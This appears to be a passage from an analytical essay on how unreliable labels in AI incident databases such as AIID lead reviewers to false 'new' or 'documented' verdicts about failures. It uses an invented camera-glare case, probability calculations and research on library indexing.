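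In the CVSS survey, Wunder and colleagues avoided metrics that depend heavily on how and where an organisation has installed the software, because short descriptions leave this out. Users still divided almost evenly on scope, and many of their comments were about what the question meant. Fuller incident reports would not resolve disagreement over its meaning.

CVSS also differs from AI incident coding because it rates weaknesses that someone might exploit rather than events. It has official worked examples, which allowed Wunder and colleagues to identify questions that most users got wrong, whereas the causes of many AI incidents have no such reference answers.

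## When disagreement undermines a verdict that a failure is already documented

A precedent verdict is a reviewer's decision that a failure is already documented or that it is new. Reviewers who search by label can miss a precedent because an annotator filed it under a different label, or mistake a different failure for a precedent because it has the same label. Disagreement between annotators is much less likely to cause these errors when the database holds several precedents, the annotators did not all make the same mistake, and the reviewer reads the records before deciding.

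### From labels to a verdict

Pittaras and McGregor wanted GMF labels to help companies learn when a system under development is subject to "previously experienced failure modes". Paeth and colleagues explain that AIID's Risk Checklists, which search by these labels, are meant to illustrate risks. A few good examples are enough to illustrate a risk, but a reviewer who wants to declare a failure new needs more, because that is a claim about every incident in the database.

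The AI Incident Database (AIID) may have withdrawn Risk Checklists, since the feature is missing from the site menu on an August 2026 blog post. Users can still filter by label in Discover, the database's search tool. They open the "Classifications" tab, find a field such as "Known AI Technical Failure" and click on a value. AIID compares this to filtering products on a shopping website, but its labels can be less certain than product measurements because an annotator may have had to guess why a system failed.

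A reviewer who searches by label first chooses a label for the new failure. She then compares the failure with the records under that label and decides whether any is similar enough to count as a precedent. Two reviewers can disagree at either step, even if the annotators labelled every record correctly.

### Two kinds of wrong verdict

This case and its records are invented. A swimming pool operator tests a camera system that alerts lifeguards to swimmers in trouble. On sunny afternoons the system misses some of these swimmers because glare off the water washes out part of the picture. In three of the database's 100 incidents, low sun had blinded a camera in the same way. The systems involved were a delivery robot, a tractor and a railway crossing monitor. Annotators filed all three incidents under "generalization failure" because the systems had met conditions unlike their training data.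 AIID's editors would not link any of them to the pool case as a variant, because variants must involve the same system.

The first reviewer thinks the developer used too few recordings of sunny afternoons, so she filters by "limited dataset". She reads all 15 records under that label, finds nothing about glare and decides that the failure is new. The operator then spends weeks looking for a fix, although the robot's manufacturer had already solved the problem by adding a second camera at a different angle.

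The second reviewer filters by "generalization failure" and gets 60 records. The first few are about cars that failed to detect pedestrians at night or in heavy rain. He concludes that the failure is documented, because cameras are known to miss people in difficult conditions. He is right, but only by luck, because he stopped before reaching the three incidents that involved glare.

| | Database contains the three glare incidents | Database contains no glare incidents |
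|---|---|---|
| First reviewer, who filters by "limited dataset" | "New" (wrong) | "New" (right) |
| Second reviewer, who filters by "generalization failure" | "Documented" (right) | "Documented" (wrong) |

Each reviewer would have reached the same verdict whether or not the precedents existed. The first reviewer wrongly called the failure "new", a mistake that usually leads to duplicated work and a remedy that comes too late. If there had been no glare incidents, the second reviewer's "documented" verdict would have been false. A false "documented" verdict can do more harm, because people may stop investigating a failure they think someone else has explained. The operator might also copy the wrong remedy, such as training the system on more night-time footage, which would do nothing about glare.

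### How often a second reviewer would agree

No published study appears to have measured how consistently people reach precedent verdicts about AI incidents. The nearest evidence is the blind test by Mengesha and colleagues, in which people judging whether records matched a question about autonomous vehicles had an average kappa of 0.56. The results below are calculations of what that level of agreement would mean for precedent verdicts, and do not come from any study.

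If two reviewers each call a share $q$ of failures documented, and their agreement has a kappa of $\kappa$, they disagree on a share $2q(1-q)(1-\kappa)$ of all failures. In half of these disagreements, the first reviewer is the one who said "documented". Dividing that half by $q$ gives the chance that the second reviewer rejects a "documented" verdict from the first, which is $(1-q)(1-\kappa)$. The chance that the second reviewer confirms it is therefore

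$$P(\text{second says documented} \mid \text{first says documented}) = q + \kappa(1-q)$$

If kappa is 0, the second reviewer confirms the verdict only as often as he calls any failure documented. If kappa is 1, he always confirms it. The same reasoning gives $1 - q + \kappa q$ for a "new" verdict. At a kappa of 0.56:

| Share of failures each reviewer calls documented | "Documented" confirmed | "New" confirmed | Reviewers disagree | Lowest possible average error rate |
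|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 96% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| 30% | 69% | 87% | 18.5% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 78% | 78% | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| 80% | 91% | 65% | 14.1% | 7.0% |

A second reviewer is more likely to reject whichever verdict is rarer. In a field where nearly every failure has a precedent, the second reviewer would overturn about a third of "new" verdicts. They would overturn two in five "documented" verdicts in a field where precedents are scarce, even though the two reviewers agree on 92% of all failures.

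The last column is half the disagreement rate, which is the lowest the reviewers' average error rate can be if each failure has one right answer. As with labels, at least one of two disagreeing reviewers must then be wrong, and the average error rate is higher if they ever make the same mistake.

This lower limit doesn't show which kind of mistake the reviewers made. In the first row, out of 100 failures, both reviewers would call about six documented, and each would call another four documented that the other calls new. Those eight disputes could involve eight false "new" verdicts, if all the disputed failures have precedents, or eight false "documented" verdicts, if none do. There may also be no right answer if it is unclear how similar two failures have to be, in which case the disputes show that the standard is vague.

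The kappa for precedent verdicts could be quite different from 0.56. The vehicle question specified who was at risk and what happened to them, but not why the system failed. Two crashes could match it even if one car had failed to detect a cyclist and the other had braked for no reason. Raters also judged records that the researchers had already selected, so the test did not include searching for them. Adding a search and a judgement about causes would probably lower agreement. But a reviewer needs only one good precedent, so two reviewers who disagree about many individual records could still reach the same verdict.

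In a direct test, reviewers would read descriptions of new failures and each search the database alone. They would have to name the precedent they relied on, because two people can both say "documented" while citing unrelated incidents. The test would also need to be fairly large, since with 200 failures, half of them documented, a kappa of 0.56 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.67.

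### How misfiled precedents lead to false "new" verdicts

Whether a misfiled record changes the verdict depends on how many other precedents there are. Assume that each precedent has a chance $p$ of carrying the label that the reviewer searches for, and that annotators labelled each one independently. The chance that a search misses all $n$ precedents is then

$$P(\text{all missed}) = (1-p)^n$$

This is also a calculation, with an assumed value of $p$. If $p$ is 0.6, the search misses a single precedent 40% of the time, both of two precedents 16% of the time, and all of three 6.4% of the time. A false "new" verdict is therefore fairly unlikely for common failures, even when labels are unreliable. It is most likely for a failure that has happened only once, which may be when a developer most needs the warning.

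Missing labels can be a bigger problem than wrong ones. If GMF labels cover only about 13% of AIID's 1,460 incidents, as they would if nobody had added any since 2024, then $p$ would be only 0.13 even if every label were correct. If a failure had three precedents, a search would miss all three 66% of the time. If each labelled incident also had only a 60% chance of having the right label, the search would miss all three 78% of the time.

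Some precedents never reach the database. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an incident has to pass. Someone must notice the harm, attribute it to AI and keep a record of it. The record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. In their example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the company eventually replaces the model. A reviewer who later finds a similar fault would call it new, no matter how well the annotators had done their work.

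The formula also assumes that labelling errors are independent, which is often doubtful. A single language model assigned the AI Incident Database's MIT labels, so if it misunderstands one kind of failure, it may misfile every example in the same way. GMF's annotators look at the labels of similar incidents before choosing their own, which can spread an early mistake. In the pool case, all three glare incidents had the same label, so the first reviewer was no less likely to miss all three than to miss one.

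The table compares three situations in which each precedent has a 60% chance of carrying the searched label. In the middle column, annotators file every precedent under other labels 20% of the time. The rest of the time, each precedent independently has a 75% chance of getting the searched label. In the last column, annotators always give all precedents the same label.

| Precedents in the database | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
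|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% missed | 40% missed | 40% missed |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21.3% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20.0% | 40% |

Ten precedents make a false "new" verdict almost impossible if annotators' errors are independent. When the errors are partly shared, the risk never falls below 20%, however many precedents exist, because annotators may put all of them in the wrong category.

One advantage of shared misfiling is that finding one misfiled precedent probably reveals the label that leads to the others. If the first reviewer had come across the delivery robot some other way, she could have searched under its label and found the tractor and the railway monitor too. Independent errors would scatter the precedents across labels, so finding one would help less with finding the rest.

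### How broad categories lead to false "documented" verdicts

Some labels cover so many incidents that sharing one is little evidence of a shared failure. In the AI Incident Database, the MIT domain "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" contains 261 incidents, and "Malicious Actors & Misuse" contains 283. Subdomains do not always narrow the search much. MIT reports that 329 of the 426 incidents in its tracker's malicious use domain belong to a single subdomain, "Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". If a shared label were enough, almost any new scam would count as already documented, even if it used a new method.

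GMF has finer labels, but Pittaras and McGregor kept them general so that each would apply to many incidents. For example, they use "Clustering" rather than "K-Means Clustering", which is a specific method of grouping data. This makes sense for a taxonomy with few labelled incidents, since very narrow labels might apply to only one incident each. But because the labels are general, incidents that share one should still be compared in more detail.

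Merging categories can raise agreement between annotators while making this problem worse. The invented database has 15 incidents under "limited dataset", 60 under "generalization failure" and 25 under other causes. If a second annotator uses each label as often as the first but disagrees on 20 incidents, always over whether the cause was a limited dataset or a generalization failure, agreement is 80% and kappa is 0.64. Merging the two labels into "failure outside training conditions" removes every disagreement and raises kappa to 1.00.

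After the merger, the first reviewer's search would return the three glare incidents, so she could avoid the false "new" verdict, but she would have to read 75 records instead of 15. The merger would not help the second reviewer, who already had too many records and stopped after the first few. Both reviewers would see a long list of systems that had failed in unfamiliar conditions, and either could take its length as proof that the pool failure was documented. The annotators would stop disagreeing because the new label would not require them to separate the two causes.

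Careful reading reduces this risk, but a longer list still gives the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. If the pool failure were new, and the reviewer had a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each record as a precedent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance would be 26% for 15 records, 70% for 60 and 78% for 75. These figures assume independent mistakes. A reviewer with a loose standard of similarity would probably accept several records and a strict one would accept none, so the risk would rise less with the length of the list. But one wrong acceptance is enough for a false "documented" verdict, while a false "new" verdict requires the reviewer to miss every precedent.

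### What research on library indexing adds

Librarians have studied a similar problem for much longer. An indexer assigns subject terms to a document, and a searcher must later choose one of the same terms to find it. *Inter-indexer consistency studies, 1954-1975* (Leonard, 1977) reviews two decades of research on how often indexers choose the same terms.

Reich and Biever (1991), in *Indexing consistency*, studied documents that two organisations had indexed with the same thesaurus. The terms were consistent only 24% of the time in one sample and 45% in another. The organisations differed in how many aspects of a document they indexed, which concepts they considered important and what policies they followed. The thesaurus was also highly specific, which made exact matches harder. Reich and Biever conclude that searchers often need broad strategies to find enough documents.

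These percentages give a rough idea of how realistic 0.6 is as a value for $p$. If Reich and Biever's measure works like the Jaccard index, and both organisations assigned about the same number of terms, then each organisation used about 39% of the other's terms in the first sample and 62% in the second. If errors were independent, a searcher who chose terms as one organisation would, and searched records indexed by the other, would miss all three of three relevant documents 23% of the time at the first rate and 5% at the second.

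Similar research exists on MEDLINE, a database of more than 32 million biomedical citations. Its records carry standard subject headings, so a search for "myocardial infarction" can also find an article that mentions only "heart attacks" (*Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, 2025), provided the article has the right heading. In *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025) checked records from early 2023 that software had indexed and found that the headings represented the article's main concepts in only 53% of them.

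Better indexing can remove many wrong labels while adding few of the missing ones. *12 years on*, a review of the indexing software used for MEDLINE, compares its performance in 2007 and 2014. Precision, the share of suggested headings that were correct, doubled from 30% to 60%. Recall, the share of correct headings that the software suggested, rose only from 52% to 56%. The developers had concentrated on precision. A similar improvement in an incident database would help prevent false "documented" verdicts by removing many wrong labels, but almost as many precedents would still lack the label that a reviewer searched for.

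The same review found that the software was about as consistent with human indexers as human indexers had been with each other in earlier studies. The software could therefore match human consistency without finding nearly all the right headings.

Indexing errors in MEDLINE also tend to affect some subjects more than others. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, a review of research on the software, found that the software had indexed work on intersex populations poorly, and that articles on pharmacy, genetics and allied health were more likely to have missing or wrong headings. Errors concentrated in particular subjects are hard to overcome by adding more records. If software labels AI incidents in the same uneven way, a reviewer could safely rely on it for common failures but miss nearly every precedent for an unusual one.

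Consistency between indexers does not guarantee better retrieval, though some library researchers have reported that the two go together. Researchers have also often treated consistency as a sign of good indexing. Cooper (1969), in *Is interindexer consistency a hobgoblin?*, stated two hypotheses about how consistency and indexing quality might be connected and refuted both with a counterexample.

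A search for incident precedents depends on whether the reviewer and the annotators would choose the same label, which a kappa between annotators does not measure. If every annotator files ten precedents under "limited dataset", their agreement is perfect, but a reviewer who searches for "distributional bias" finds none of them. If the annotators are split and each precedent has an even chance of either label, their agreement is poor, but the reviewer finds about five and correctly concludes that the failure is already documented.

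### Ways to rely less on labels

Reviewers can read the records and use labels only to make a shortlist, which helps especially against false "documented" verdicts. If the second reviewer had been required to name a precedent and explain how it matched, he would have noticed that a car that fails to detect pedestrians at night does not have a glare problem. Others can also easily check a "documented" verdict by reading the incident it cites, whereas a "new" verdict is harder to check because the reviewer has no record to cite.

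A reviewer who reads every record on the shortlist, as the first one did, will still miss precedents that are not on it. Shortlists can also be long. The version of AIID that Mengesha and colleagues used had 6,787 reports on 1,405 incidents, or nearly five per incident. At that rate, the 92 incidents with "Generalization Failure" as a known or potential cause could have more than 400 reports, many of which would not explain the fault.

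Software that processes incident reports for a reviewer may have less information than the reviewer assumes. By default, the language model in Mengesha and colleagues' tool gets only an incident's title, short description and the names of the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. Users can add the text of one report, cut to 4,000 characters. If the only mention of low sun were in the third news article about a crash, the model would have no way to find it.

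Another reply is that reviewers can avoid categories by using full-text search. According to the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries*, Discover can search the text of incidents as well as their labels. The first reviewer could have typed "glare" and might have found the delivery robot within seconds. Text search works best when a failure has a distinctive name that reporters are likely to use.

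But journalists might have written "low sun", "bright light" or "dazzled" instead of "glare", and a search for one phrase would miss the others. Spelling can matter too. *Trends in use of the new MeSH term “overdiagnosis”* finds that a few medical studies hyphenate the word, and recommends searching for both forms. It also recommends combining text searches with subject headings, because each finds articles that the other misses.

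Combining label search with text search could help incident databases a lot. If a label search finds each precedent 60% of the time, a text search finds it 50% of the time, and their failures are independent, the two together miss a single precedent 20% of the time. When there are three precedents, they miss all three less than 1% of the time. Text search also protects against shared misfiling, since a wrong label doesn't change the words in a news report. It may still fail for other reasons, for example if no reporter knew that the sun had caused the problem.

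AIID is also small compared with MEDLINE. A reviewer could read the titles of all 1,460 incidents, at five seconds each, in about two hours. This search would not depend on any annotator's choice of label, though it would miss some precedents because titles usually describe what happened and not why.

A newer approach compares the purposes of systems. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) calls GMF's human annotation of goals "time consuming and speculative". It also rejects matching by product name, because a widely used model will have incidents from many unrelated applications, while a system built on a different model may carry the same risk. The paper describes a method from Trustible, which sells AI governance software and employs Kornilova. A language model writes a short statement of what the system in each incident was meant to do, worded as it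 might have been before deployment, and a similar statement for the company's own system. Software then ranks the incidents by how close their statements are in meaning to the one for the company's system.

This method can link two code-completion tools made by different companies even if nobody has labelled either one. It would be less useful in the pool case. A drowning detector, a tractor and a delivery robot have very different purposes, so the incidents that best explain the failure would probably rank low. The method shows a developer what has gone wrong in similar uses, but a precedent verdict also needs failures of the same kind in other uses. Kornilova and colleagues publish no figures for how often the method's matches are correct or how often people agree with them. They warn that finding no match is not evidence that there is no risk, because incidents that attract media or academic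 attention are more likely to be in the database.

The last reply is that some disagreements have no bearing on precedent. MIT's two reviewers had a weighted kappa of only 0.31 for the severity of harm, but two people can disagree about how serious an incident was and still agree about what went wrong. One annotator might rate the tractor's collision with a fence as negligible and another might rate it as moderate, but glare blinded its camera either way. The same is true of many disputes about intangible harm. Annotators may disagree about whether the bald official at the Scottish football match suffered any harm, but the camera clearly mistook his head for the ball.

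Severity matters if the reviewer uses it to decide which records to read. If the first annotator's rating had been published, a reviewer who filters out incidents below "moderate" would miss the tractor incident, a possible precedent for a failure that could kill a swimmer. Severity also matters when the question is about consequences, such as whether this kind of failure has ever caused a death. Agreement about causes is more relevant to whether two failures are the same. In the study of incidents involving children, two members of the research team agreed about causes with an alpha of 0.67, and an outside reviewer would probably agree with them less often.
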